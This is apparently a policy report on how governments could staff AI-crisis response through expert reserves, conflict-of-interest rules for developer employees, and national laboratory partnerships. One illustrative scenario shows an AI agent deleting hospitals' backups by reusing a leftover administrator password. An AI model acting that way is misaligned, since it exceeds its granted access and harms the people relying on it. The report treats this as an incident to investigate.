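Now suppose that CAISSI approaches her in January 2027. It appoints her as an occasional technical consultant under Schedule A, makes her a Special Government Employee and starts the paperwork for a Top Secret clearance. Even if the clearance takes 13 months, she has it by February 2028. She has also joined an exercise or two and has a working laptop ready. CAISSI calls her on the Monday, and she is reading logs on the Tuesday. Working five days a week, she can stay until early September.

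Her employer could still refuse to release her, since nothing in her appointment obliges it to. If the company uses a model from the same supplier, it will want her to check that model first. CAISSI should ask the company in January 2027 whether it would release her, and have a second person on the list.

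## Setting up a reserve of vetted AI experts

A reserve corps would do for dozens of experts what CAISSI did for one engineer in the second version of that example. Members keep their ordinary jobs, but the government vets, appoints and trains them in advance and can call them in when a crisis starts. Americans have proposed such a corps for digital or AI specialists at least four times since 2021. In June 2026 President Trump told officials to start building one. By early December little of it was public except a draft website that went online by mistake.

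### The American proposals

The idea of a reserve came partly from cybersecurity. In 2020 a commission created by Congress to study military and civilian service recommended a civilian cybersecurity reserve, a proposal MeriTalk considered ready for legislation. A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps whose members would serve at least 38 days a year. Federal News Network reported that the corps was modeled on the National Guard, whose schedule of one weekend a month and two weeks a year adds up to 38 days. NSCAI's vice-chair, Robert Work, described a five-year commitment in an interview excerpted by WestExec Advisors.

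NSCAI intended its reserve more for regular part-time work than for emergencies. Members would work as Special Government Employees, advising agencies, teaching staff, sorting data and helping to build software. Someone who worked 38 days a year would do about a sixth of a full-time employee's work, and the commission accepted that part-timers could not replace permanent staff. But after a year or two, members would know an agency's people and computer systems, unlike experts who had only signed a standby agreement.

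Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, turned the idea into a bill in 2021, but it did not pass. The federal employees' union AFGE opposed a proposal to pilot a cyber reserve in the Defense Department. According to Defense One, the union argued that the pilot would weaken the merit principles behind federal hiring. Any reserve that skips open competition will face the same complaint, and publishing the selection criteria would be an easy way to answer it.

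The Institute for Law & AI and its partners proposed a National AI Reserve Corps for crises. They think it might be the only one of their recommendations that could meet the need by itself. A programme office, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator", would recruit independent researchers and people from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. It would start each person's security clearance as soon as it chose them. Because one office would send reservists wherever they were needed, agencies would have less reason to compete for the same people.

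Reservists on duty could receive ordinary federal pay, a capped stipend, or a higher rate if Congress allowed it. The government would encourage their employers to make up any difference from their usual salaries. Reservists would also have job protection similar to that of military reservists, whose employers must normally take them back after service. Congress set a precedent for protecting civilians in 2022, when it extended that right to the civilian reservists of FEMA, the disaster agency.

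Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from many institutions and have rarely worked together or under federal crisis procedures. The proposed remedy is to hold joint exercises perhaps twice a year, some of them alongside AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway.

The researchers left the choice of home agency open. The White House has prestige but little operational capacity, and a new president could drop the programme. The Energy Department has scientists and long experience of working with universities, though emergency response is not its main job. Homeland Security has emergency powers and already moves staff around in disasters. But several researchers at frontier developers said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and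 their objections to some of its work. Staff at NIST's CAISI would know which experts to call, but CAISI is small, overloaded and inexperienced in crises. It may be better to divide the job, with a large department handling contracts, pay and clearances while CAISI helps choose and train the members.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would work for the government up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. It would build on the US Tech Force, a programme that the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. The institute suggests that Congress authorise $100 million for a War Department pilot, to cover pay and clearances, and that the department start a smaller pilot immediately under existing law.

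The US Tech Force's first year suggests that a reserve organised the same way could easily have a long list of volunteers but few people ready to start. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, and the plan was for cohorts of 1,000. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the programme had brought in about 500 engineers eleven months after the announcement. LawAI's *US Tech Force* had warned of friction because the Office of Personnel Management finds the candidates but each agency has to hire, equip and pay them.

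*America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, June 2026) proposes a Cleared AI Talent Reserve, a pool of experts from industry and universities who already hold security clearances and can start at short notice. The advocacy group wants Congress to write the reserve into the annual defence bill so that the reserve has its own funding and outlasts the present administration. The House draft provisions it listed at the time included a pilot to bring the Tech Force into the War Department, but no reserve.

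| Scheme | Home | Time served | When members work | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Reserve Digital Corps, 2021 | Individual agencies | At least 38 days a year | Regularly | Needed Congress |
| National AI Reserve Corps, 2025 | White House, Energy, Homeland Security or NIST | Up to 130 days a year | In a crisis, or when an agency asks | Its own appropriation, plus repayments from agencies |
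| Tech Force Reserve, 2026 | War Department pilot | Up to 130 days a year | Part-time | $100 million suggested |
| Cleared AI Talent Reserve, 2026 | National security agencies | Not specified | In a crisis | Through the defence bill |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve, 2026 | OPM, with Homeland Security | Not specified | "As needed" | No dedicated money |

The schemes from 2025 and 2026 have no target size. As a rough guide, $100 million would pay almost 1,000 people for 130 days each at the top ordinary federal salary of $195,200 a year. That estimate includes $5,000 per person for a security clearance but no other overheads. It is also more than ten times as many people as CAISI could direct.

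### The reserve ordered in June 2026

The last scheme in the table is the only one the government has begun to build. In section 5(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "establishing" the reserve, but OPM could meet the memorandum's wording without enrolling anybody.

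The memorandum leaves almost everything else to OPM. It has no rules on pay, training, job protection or who may call members in, and the work depends on available funding. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, observes that the text does not explain how the reserve will be created. OPM also has fewer people to work this out, having lost a third of its workforce by July, according to *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* (Heckman, 2026).

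CAISSI has much of the government's civilian experience of testing frontier models, but it has no formal role in setting up the reserve and no guaranteed say in whom OPM recruits. OPM must coordinate with Homeland Security and consult the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, the budget office and three of the president's advisers. That list omits the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, and Trump did not address the memorandum to it either. CAISSI may have some informal influence, since one of the three advisers is Michael Kratsios, and senior CAISSI officials were reportedly moving to his office in the autumn.

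The text would not stop reservists from helping CAISSI, because their job is to support "Federal efforts" on AI and national security. But that broad purpose would give CAISSI only a weak claim to reservists when the Pentagon wants the same people. CAISSI would have a stronger claim with a written agreement that lets it request reservists directly and specifies who pays for them.

On 1 December OPM briefly published a page at scout.gov recruiting technologists from private companies for an on-call AI reserve. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises its report. Members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, explaining where advanced models are reliable and where they fail, which is close to CAISSI's everyday work. They would probably be Special Government Employees,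 and OPM was still working on the conflict-of-interest rules.

This is very probably the Strategic Reserve. OPM is responsible for it, its members are outside AI experts who would work on national security, and an agency spokesperson connected the page with Trump's summer order to gather such people. Trump had also told OPM, in an executive order signed on 2 June, to expand the Tech Force's cybersecurity recruitment, but that involved placing staff in agencies, not keeping volunteers on call. The evidence is a second-hand account of a draft, and the final terms may differ.

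Two of the draft terms could make the reserve much smaller. Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold those clearances, the reserve will mostly attract defence contractors and former officials, and miss many of the engineers who build frontier models. If OPM intends to sponsor new clearances, people who apply this winter may not see secret material until the second half of 2027 or later. The posts also appear to be unpaid. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told The Washington Sun that this kind of arrangement "has been tried, and it has been difficult."

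### Volunteer cyber units and the EU's scientific panel

The closest working examples are in cybersecurity. After cyberattacks disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, volunteers formed what became the Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary force under the Ministry of Defence. Many members work in IT and train together in their own time. They can help civilian authorities as well as the armed forces, so they can respond to an attack on a bank or ministry even if it does not count as an act of war.

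Britain announced a joint cyber reserve in 2013 and made its members military reservists. They get paid for training days and earn a yearly bonus for completing the training. The government can compel them to serve when it calls them out. An employer can ask for a delay or an exemption if losing the person would seriously harm the business, and can claim some of its extra costs. With rules like these, AISI would not have to negotiate with each company over releasing its staff during an emergency. But the existing rules apply only to military reservists, so AISI would need either a separate agreement with each employer or a new law.

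There is too little public data on membership, call-outs and departures to estimate what share of the British or Estonian unit would turn up in a real emergency. The two examples are therefore better evidence that specialists will join such a unit than that it would work well in an emergency.

Michigan's experience is more useful for deciding when to call people in. The state created a volunteer cyber corps in 2013, but at first the volunteers could deploy only after the governor declared a state of emergency. Most cyberattacks on a town or a school never reach that level, and in 2017 the state changed the law so that the volunteers could help with smaller incidents. An AI reserve that only the president could activate might go unused for years, and its members would get no practice during that time.

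The European Union has a standby body specifically for AI. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, appointed for renewable two-year terms, advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and helps develop ways to test them. National authorities can also ask panel members for help with enforcement, sometimes for a fee.

The panel can also act on its own initiative. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons and the supporting facts. The European Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, and if necessary require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. None of the American schemes gives reservists a comparable way to report a risk. CAISSI could easily add one by giving its reservists a named contact and promising an answer within, say, two days.

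Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which makes their alerts easier to trust but also means they know less about unreleased models than the people who build them. The 60 experts are spread across many countries and most have full-time jobs, so an institute that copied the panel could use it for advice but would still need other people to read logs overnight.

### Whether reservists would turn up

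The most serious objection to a reserve is that its members' employers will want them in the same crisis. The Institute for Law & AI found that employers may resist lending staff when those staff are most valuable to them.

A partial exception is a company whose model was involved in the crisis. It would have the strongest reason to release its staff, because being seen to help might limit the damage to its reputation, but it would also have the most to gain from influencing the investigation. The institute therefore couldn't count the company's engineers as reservists for that case, though they might be useful as witnesses and guides to the model.

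Recruiting from a wider range of organizations reduces the risk of losing many members at once. Suppose a reserve of 60 people has ten from each of six developers. If two developers refuse to release their staff, the reserve loses 20 people. If it had recruited five from each developer and the other 30 from universities, nonprofits and independent research, it would lose ten. However, fewer members would have inside knowledge of the newest models.

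A second worry is that skills go out of date. This applies more to a list of former officials than to a reserve of working engineers, who keep up with the field at their employers' expense. Reservists do forget how the government works, including its software, its chain of command and who is on the permanent team. Two exercises a year should help them remember. The institute also needs to review the reserve's mix of skills regularly, since the specialists it wanted in 2024 may not be the ones it needs in 2027.

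Volunteers also leave because they move abroad, change jobs, have children or lose interest after two years without a call. If 15% of a 75-person reserve left each year and nobody replaced them, 46 would remain after three years. To stay at 75, the reserve would have to recruit about 11 people a year. If vetting took a year, about 11 more people would be waiting for clearance at any time.

NSCAI's regular service is one way to keep members interested, because they do useful work even in a quiet year. But it leaves fewer days for a crisis. A Special Government Employee is expected to work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period, so one who spends 38 days on routine projects has 92 left, a little over 18 working weeks. That should be enough for most emergencies. If someone unexpectedly has to work past 130 days in a crisis, they keep the status until the end of that period.

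Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the Strategic Reserve in particular, because a reserve that rests on a presidential memorandum has no money of its own and the next president can end it with a signature. The usual answer is that this route is faster, since OPM can create a new hiring category by itself, while a bill may take years, as the supporters of the 2021 proposal discovered. But only Congress can give reservists a right to return to their jobs or authorize pay above the normal federal limits. The Institute for Law & AI also thinks that even a reserve created by the executive would probably need congressional support for its programme office.

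The two routes can run in sequence. OPM could enrol a first group now under existing rules while Congress works on pay and job protection. The law could be short, since Congress often grants special hiring powers in a sentence or two, as when it let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts. However, even a reserve authorised by law would need Congress to vote to fund it each year.

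A broader criticism is that a reserve may distract from the loss of permanent staff. More than a thousand people have left the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Wolfram. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told The Washington Sun that temporary outside advisers were a "band aid" that would not be enough. The criticism would apply less to AISI, which has more permanent staff, than to Washington, where the government is recruiting reservists while cutting the workforce they would report to.

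### Building a reserve in the right order

An institute should base the size of its reserve on the jobs it needs to fill. Staffing five posts around the clock takes about 25 people. If 70% of reservists are well, in the country and free to come, employers release 60% of those, and 80% of those released have no conflict of interest in the case, about a third of the reserve can serve. The reserve would therefore need about 75 members.

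Members needed = 25 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 74

On these guesses, a reserve has to enrol about three people for every one who turns up. The result is most sensitive to the share of people employers release. If they released 90% instead of 60%, 50 members would be enough.

The next decision is who may call members in, and for what. Michigan's example supports having two levels of authority. The institute's director might be able to call in up to ten people for two weeks, without further approval, for an incident the permanent team cannot handle alone. A minister or cabinet secretary would approve anything larger. The rules should also name the official who decides between competing requests, because the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CAISSI could all ask for the same specialist in backdoors on the first day.

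Lawyers then choose the form of appointment. CAISI's quickest option is probably to combine the Schedule A category for occasional technical consultants with Special Government Employee status. OPM could later replace that Schedule A category with one written for AI emergencies. AISI could use temporary appointments of up to two years, or standby contracts for people who do not want to join the civil service.

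CAISSI needs to secure funding before it recruits, or the first members will be left waiting for unfunded clearances. At just over $5,000 each, 74 Top Secret clearances would cost at least $370,000, nearly 4% of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation, not counting pay, laptops or exercises. CAISSI could start with 25 members and add more once it had the funds. It would also need someone to run the reserve every day, since members' contact details soon go out of date if nobody updates them.

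The institute should wait until then to approach candidates, and should approach their employers at the same time. A short written agreement could set out how much notice the company will get, how long it will release the person for, who pays, and when it may refuse. Some companies won't sign, and it is better to learn that while there is still time to recruit somebody else.

Vetting is the slowest step, but members can prepare while they wait by training on open-weight models, learning the institute's testing software and meeting the permanent staff who would direct them. AISI's Inspect is free, so they could practise on it at home. Once members have their clearances, at least one exercise a year should use classified systems, because passwords, secure rooms and access lists tend to fail when reservists are first called in.

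The institute can then test the reserve with an unannounced call on an ordinary weekday. It would record how many members answered within four hours, how many could start the next day, and how many had their employer's consent. Those results should replace the guesses in the formula. If only 15 of 74 people could start the next day, the institute would need a much larger reserve or firmer agreements with employers.

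The institute also needs a procedure for sending reservists home. Before leaving, each reservist should hand over their notes and unfinished work to a named member of the permanent staff, return their equipment and record the days they served. The institute should then ask employers how the absence went, because a company that lost its best security engineer for six weeks and heard nothing from the government afterwards is unlikely to release her again.

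## Handling conflicts of interest when experts work for AI developers

When an AI model fails, the people who understand it best usually work for the company that built it, and many of the next best work for its rivals. Most of them also own or expect to receive shares whose value depends partly on what investigators conclude. An institute that excludes all of them may never find out what went wrong, but if it lets them in without restrictions, outsiders may not believe its findings.

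An engineer might go easy on their own employer, for example by blaming a customer's settings for a fault in the model. An engineer from a rival company might be tempted to be too harsh, since a damaging finding or a long shutdown would send customers to the rival. Either of them might learn how another developer trains or protects its models and bring that knowledge back to their employer without copying any files. Officials also often write new rules after an emergency, and an adviser could steer them towards requirements that the adviser's own company already meets.

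Having once worked for a developer is a smaller problem than still being paid by one. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. All three may still have friends at those companies, but the companies no longer pay their salaries. A former employee who kept a large shareholding, however, may have more at stake than a current employee who joined last month, so an institute should ask about shares as well as salaries.

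### The American rules

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bans government employees, including Special Government Employees, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the ban also covers the interests of a spouse and of any outside organisation that employs the person or is negotiating to hire them. An engineer on leave from a developer therefore has a conflict in that company's affairs even if she owns no shares. The statute lists advice and investigation among the ways of taking part, so the ban applies even if she serves only as an adviser or fact-finder.

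Before starting work, an expert has to disclose their assets, income and outside positions. An ethics lawyer compares these with the planned work. If the two overlap, the expert can stand aside from the matter (recusal), sell the asset (divestment) or ask for a waiver.

The official who appoints an expert can grant her a waiver if her financial interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C* lists other factors to weigh, including how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is and how badly the agency needs her. An emergency makes the need greater but the matter more sensitive. A more generous waiver allows the need for someone's services to outweigh the conflict, but it is only for Special Government Employees on federal advisory committees, so CAISSI could not use it for an engineer hired to read logs.

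Officials can make a waiver very narrow. NOTUS's *‘Huge Red Flag’* describes one that let a Securities and Exchange Commission official with holdings in technology companies deal with those companies only over requests for documents and information. CAISSI could copy that wording, but it should not black out the official's name as the commission did, which agencies very rarely do.

Some limits continue after the work ends. A former government employee may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. They may still work on the subject for a company, but some employers read the ban more strictly. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have told staff that if they do substantial work on a matter for the government, they cannot work on the same matter at MIT. A researcher could reasonably refuse a six-week posting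 for that reason. Federal employees also commit a crime if they disclose companies' trade secrets without authority, but an engineer will still remember which of a rival's methods failed.

### Why a 60-day expert won't sell her shares

Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that "vest", meaning that employees receive them in instalments if they stay. Suppose an engineer has a $2.4 million award that vests in quarterly instalments of $200,000 over three years. Halfway through, she owns $1.2 million in shares and is waiting for another $1.2 million. CAISSI wants to hire her for 60 days, for which she would earn about $32,000 at the top ordinary federal salary.

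She can't sell shares she has not yet received, so she could remove that conflict only by giving them up, which would cost her more than 37 times her government pay. The shares she already owns aren't easy to sell either. Staff at a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale, and selling a listed company's shares just after learning of a serious fault could break insider-trading law. Ordinary federal employees who sell to meet ethics rules can often defer the capital gains tax, but Special Government Employees cannot.

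Even if an expert employed by an AI developer sold all her equity, section 208 would still count her employer's interests as hers. She would also have to resign, which hardly anyone would do for two months' work. According to the America First Policy Institute, AI experts hesitate to join the government partly because they would have to sell most of their equity.

A separate law, section 209, bans outside pay for government work. An exemption for Special Government Employees lets an engineer on a 60-day posting keep an outside salary and continue to vest shares. Members of the US Tech Force serve too long to qualify for it. In March 2026, at the request of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's lawyers decided that Tech Force members could generally keep shares awarded earlier, if these vested on the original schedule and had no link to the government job. Kupor (2026),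 who runs OPM, called forfeiting the shares "unworkable" in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*.

The Justice Department's opinion, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), assumes that recruits would stand aside from anything affecting their home company. It also assumes that the company is large and listed, with many lines of business, and that the recruits are fairly junior and work on discrete projects. It does not consider start-ups. The opinion leaves open the harder case of a senior engineer from a company that sells little except AI models, working for a small agency that tests those models, because almost none of its assumptions fit.

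Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). He also said it was hard to know how easily Tech Force members could recuse themselves until their duties were clear. Recusal would be harder at CAISSI because most of its work concerns a handful of companies.

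OPM faces the same question for its planned reserve, and was still working on the conflict rules when its draft recruitment page appeared on 1 December. If members are unpaid Special Government Employees, as seems likely, section 209 won't be an obstacle. Section 208 will probably be harder, because OPM must decide which cases each member has to avoid and who may grant waivers. If it calls anyone in before settling this, lawyers will have to decide case by case during the emergency.

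### The British rules

Britain relies more on employment terms than on criminal law. Under the Civil Service Management Code, civil servants must declare business interests and shareholdings that their position could help them further, and follow their department's instructions on handling them. AISI's managers therefore have more freedom than CAISI's to tailor restrictions to each case. For example, they could let an engineer keep her shares but bar her from certain files.

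A secondee stays on the company's payroll, so the secondment agreement has to provide most of the safeguards. It normally covers confidentiality, conflicts and who owns anything the secondee produces. The government's rules on jobs after public service cover secondees, but generally don't require an application from someone who returns to the same employer and stays for two years. An AI engineer will most likely go straight back to the same employer, which is also where she is most likely to take secrets. AISI could add its own terms, for example barring her for six months after her return from working on a product that competes with the one she investigated.

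This flexibility has a weakness, because the managers who urgently need an engineer may also decide whether her conflict of interest matters. Someone elsewhere in the department should make that decision.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under a 2021 order from President Biden to investigate major cyber incidents. It had 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from outside. Under the ethics rules in CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the outside members served in a personal capacity as Special Government Employees and filed detailed financial disclosures. They had to stand aside from any review of their employer's products or a competitor's, and career ethics lawyers approved each decision.

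The rules had their main test in 2023, after Chinese hackers broke into senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, withdrew because she was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch took her place, as the board's chair explained in an interview (Pell, Silvers and Patja, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*, 2024). Alperovitch had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had since left and was running a think tank.

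CISA counted four recusals from the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of the Microsoft intrusion. ProPublica counted six, three of them outside members and three of them officials whose agencies sent colleagues instead. Twelve people carried out the review. Their March 2024 report called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and the company promised to adopt every recommendation.

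Despite the recusals, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress it was a mistake for the board to include competitors of the company it was reviewing, and warned that other companies might cooperate less. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an AI developer would probably make the same complaint.

The loss of three of the seven outside members also suggests that a reserve may need to be larger than estimated earlier. The estimate of about 74 reservists assumed that 80% of those released by their employers would be free of conflicts. If only four in seven were, the reserve would need about 104 people.

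*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes a problem that recusal did not solve. During an attack on US telecoms companies, victims feared that CISA, which was helping them respond, would pass their information to the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official and board member, spent considerable time assuring them that it would not. He found that they were more comfortable giving sensitive information to criminal investigators and spies. A developer could likewise withhold its logs if it thought a rival's engineer might read them, so an institute should be able to show it a written list of who has access. The board never finished its review of the attack, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and had not replaced them by that September.

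Government members can have conflicts too. Biden told the board to review the SolarWinds hack first, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies, but it never did. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that officials wanted to avoid documenting the government's negligence. The Department of Homeland Security said others had already studied the attack closely.

Critics disagreed about who should sit on such a board. Herr (2024), in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, suggested making half the members full-time, so the board would always have enough independent votes to take on a controversial case, and keeping the other half part-time for their up-to-date knowledge. He also wanted members to be able to withdraw from one stage of a review, such as writing the recommendations, without leaving the rest. Partial withdrawal would suit AI engineers, who could contribute their technical knowledge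 early on, when it matters most, and withdraw when officials discuss new rules, where their employers' interests matter most.

In *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Miller (2024) spoke for a trade association of 80 technology companies that disagreed about who should carry out reviews. Some valued industry members, while others wanted only federal employees. Miller proposed telling a company in advance who would review it and letting it ask for a member's removal on set grounds. A company could misuse this to remove the most capable investigator, so an institute should set a short deadline and let its ethics lawyer decide.

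### Advisers and contracts during COVID-19

In May 2020 President Trump chose Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, to lead the American vaccine programme. The government hired him as a contractor for $1, so the conflict rules for federal employees did not apply. After criticism, he sold about $12 million of stock options in Moderna, a vaccine maker whose board he had sat on. He kept about $10 million of GSK shares, and that July the programme promised GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion.

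The programme helped produce vaccines unusually quickly, probably in part because Slaoui knew the industry. But under his contract, the public had little more than his word that his shares had not influenced him. If CAISSI uses the same route, it should write equivalent disclosure and recusal terms into the contract.

Britain had more trouble buying protective equipment. Officials used a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers, MPs and other contacts. About one in ten suppliers in that lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. Andrew Mills, an adviser to the government's Board of Trade, also advised Ayanda Capital, which won a contract worth about £250 million. The health service could not use 50 million of Ayanda's masks as planned because they had ear loops instead of head straps.

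That November, the National Audit Office reported that departments had not always documented how they dealt with possible conflicts. Without those records, officials could not easily show that their decisions had been fair. An institute can avoid this problem by spending perhaps half an hour on a one-page note for each expert, listing their interests, the work they may do and the official who approved it.

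### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people off their employer's model | Favouring the employer | The team loses those who know the model best |
| Pairing each expert with an official | Slanted findings and copying of secrets | Takes up scarce staff time |
| Limiting experts to fact-finding | Influence over penalties and later rules | Decision-makers lose direct technical advice |
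| Blind trusts | Decisions that favour particular shares | Slow to set up; unvested shares usually can't go in |
| Publishing interests | Hidden conflicts | Some experts refuse for privacy reasons |
| Calling academics first | Direct loyalty to a developer | Less knowledge of unreleased models |

Pairing each outsider with an official is probably the most useful safeguard, but a small institute would soon run out of officials. CAISSI could free about seven technical staff in a crisis, and if each sat with one outsider, nobody would be left for other work. If each checked the work of three outsiders instead, CAISSI could take about 21, but it would be much less likely to notice a subtle bias. Reproducing each outsider's most important results is a reasonable compromise, because it catches errors as well as bias.

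Blind trusts are the least useful option for short postings. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the owner's investments without telling the owner what it buys or sells. But an engineer who puts her employer's shares into the trust still has a conflict until the trustee sells them, because she knows they are there. A 60-day posting may be over by then.

Academics should fill in the same form, since some consult for developers or rely on them for research money. An institute could start with its own staff and academics, and bring in an engineer from a rival developer only for questions that this group can't answer. It needs the failing model's own engineers from the first hour, but only to provide information.

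### When company B's model fails and the expert works for company A

Suppose hospitals report that an AI agent made by company B is deleting their backups. CAISSI wants help from an engineer at company A who designs monitoring for similar agents. She owns shares in A but not in B.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's rule would exclude her because B competes with her employer, A. Section 208 is less clear because it depends on whether the case would directly and predictably affect A's finances. If A and B are the main suppliers, suspending B's agent would probably send hospitals to A, so a careful ethics lawyer wouldn't let her advise on a suspension. The lawyer instead drafts a waiver that allows her only to work out from the logs how the agent got permission to delete files.

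The appointing official must be satisfied that her stake in A is unlikely to affect that work, and may well refuse if most of her savings are in A's shares. CAISSI could still question her as an outside witness, showing her only selected extracts.

In this case the official signs on Tuesday afternoon. Two CAISSI staff and a university researcher have been reading the logs since Monday. CAISSI tells B who the expert is and gives it until the evening to object. B asks that she not see its code or training methods, and CAISSI agrees because the logs should be enough.

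The expert starts on Wednesday with an official beside her. By Thursday she has found that the agent was reusing an administrator's password left over from an earlier task. The official repeats the test, gets the same result and writes it up. The expert does not attend the meeting about whether to suspend the agent.

On Friday another tester finds that A's agents reuse passwords in the same way. The investigation now covers A, the expert's employer, which the waiver does not allow, so she hands over her notes and leaves that afternoon. CAISSI has had her help for three days and has a finding that its own staff can defend. When CAISSI questions A about the case the following week, A has to send someone else to represent it.

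## Drawing on national laboratories and universities

In the hospital example, CAISSI lost its outside expert after three days because the investigation had reached her employer. Most scientists at national laboratories and universities don't work for an AI company, so they could stay on such a case. Some also know things that few AI engineers do, such as how to grow a pathogen or why power grids fail. Their main weakness is that few have worked with the largest models.

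### What the laboratories offer

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, 16 of them run by contractors. The department funds the work and sets its priorities, so it can move people to an urgent problem without hiring anyone. At its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), about 1,800 federal staff oversee more than 55,000 contractor employees, according to the congressional auditor, GAO. Many of these employees have security clearances and work at sites built for secret material. Only a small share work on AI, but one person interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI thought the laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realise.

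CAISSI belongs to a different department from the laboratories and can't give them orders. It would have to ask the Energy Department for help and pay for the work, and the department would first check that its own programmes would not suffer. If a laboratory scientist costs $500,000 a year with overheads, ten of them for a month would cost about $417,000, roughly half of what CAISSI might have for outside specialists in a year.

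Some laboratories already test AI models. In April 2024 NNSA specialists began checking whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear weapons, written so that the company's staff could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. In early tests on invented conversations, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. Anthropic found the technical work easier than the exchange of information,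 because the agency had to protect secrets and the company its users' data. An institute would need such a list on the first day of a crisis, so it could ask the laboratories now for similar lists on pathogens and chemical weapons.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has a group that assesses AI risks, and in 2024 it agreed to work with OpenAI to study models' bioscience abilities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a centre for AI security research that examines hardware, data and suppliers as well as models. The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also lists a cyber range, a test network on which staff can simulate large attacks. In March 2026 the centre introduced Photon, a tool that uses the laboratory's supercomputers to search models for weaknesses (Jamison, 2026, *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*). Photon should be most useful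 for open-weight models, which the laboratory can run without asking anyone's permission.

The laboratories' access to closed models depends on companies and on politics. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, including those that covered the nuclear work (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A laboratory team can therefore spend a year learning one developer's models and then lose access to them within months.

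These partnerships also make the laboratories less independent than they look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a different group of federally funded research centres, including MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the government's classified cyber tests. It argues that these centres don't rely on money from the developers they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This argument applies less well to a laboratory with a joint project at OpenAI. An institute should ask laboratories about such projects, just as it asks engineers about shares.

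### TRAINS and the British laboratories

CAISI's main formal link with the laboratories is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The centre set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The first members were the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to share expertise and equipment, develop new evaluations and run joint exercises in attacking models. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

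TRAINS gives CAISSI a list of contacts, and members who have tested models together should need less introduction. However, TRAINS does research and testing, and its announcement includes no headcount, response time or rule for deciding whose emergency comes first. The NSA, another member, has had a lead role in classified cyber testing since June, so it might want the same laboratory staff as CAISSI in a cyber crisis. The members could settle this with a two-page annex naming a duty contact at each laboratory and specifying who decides between competing requests.

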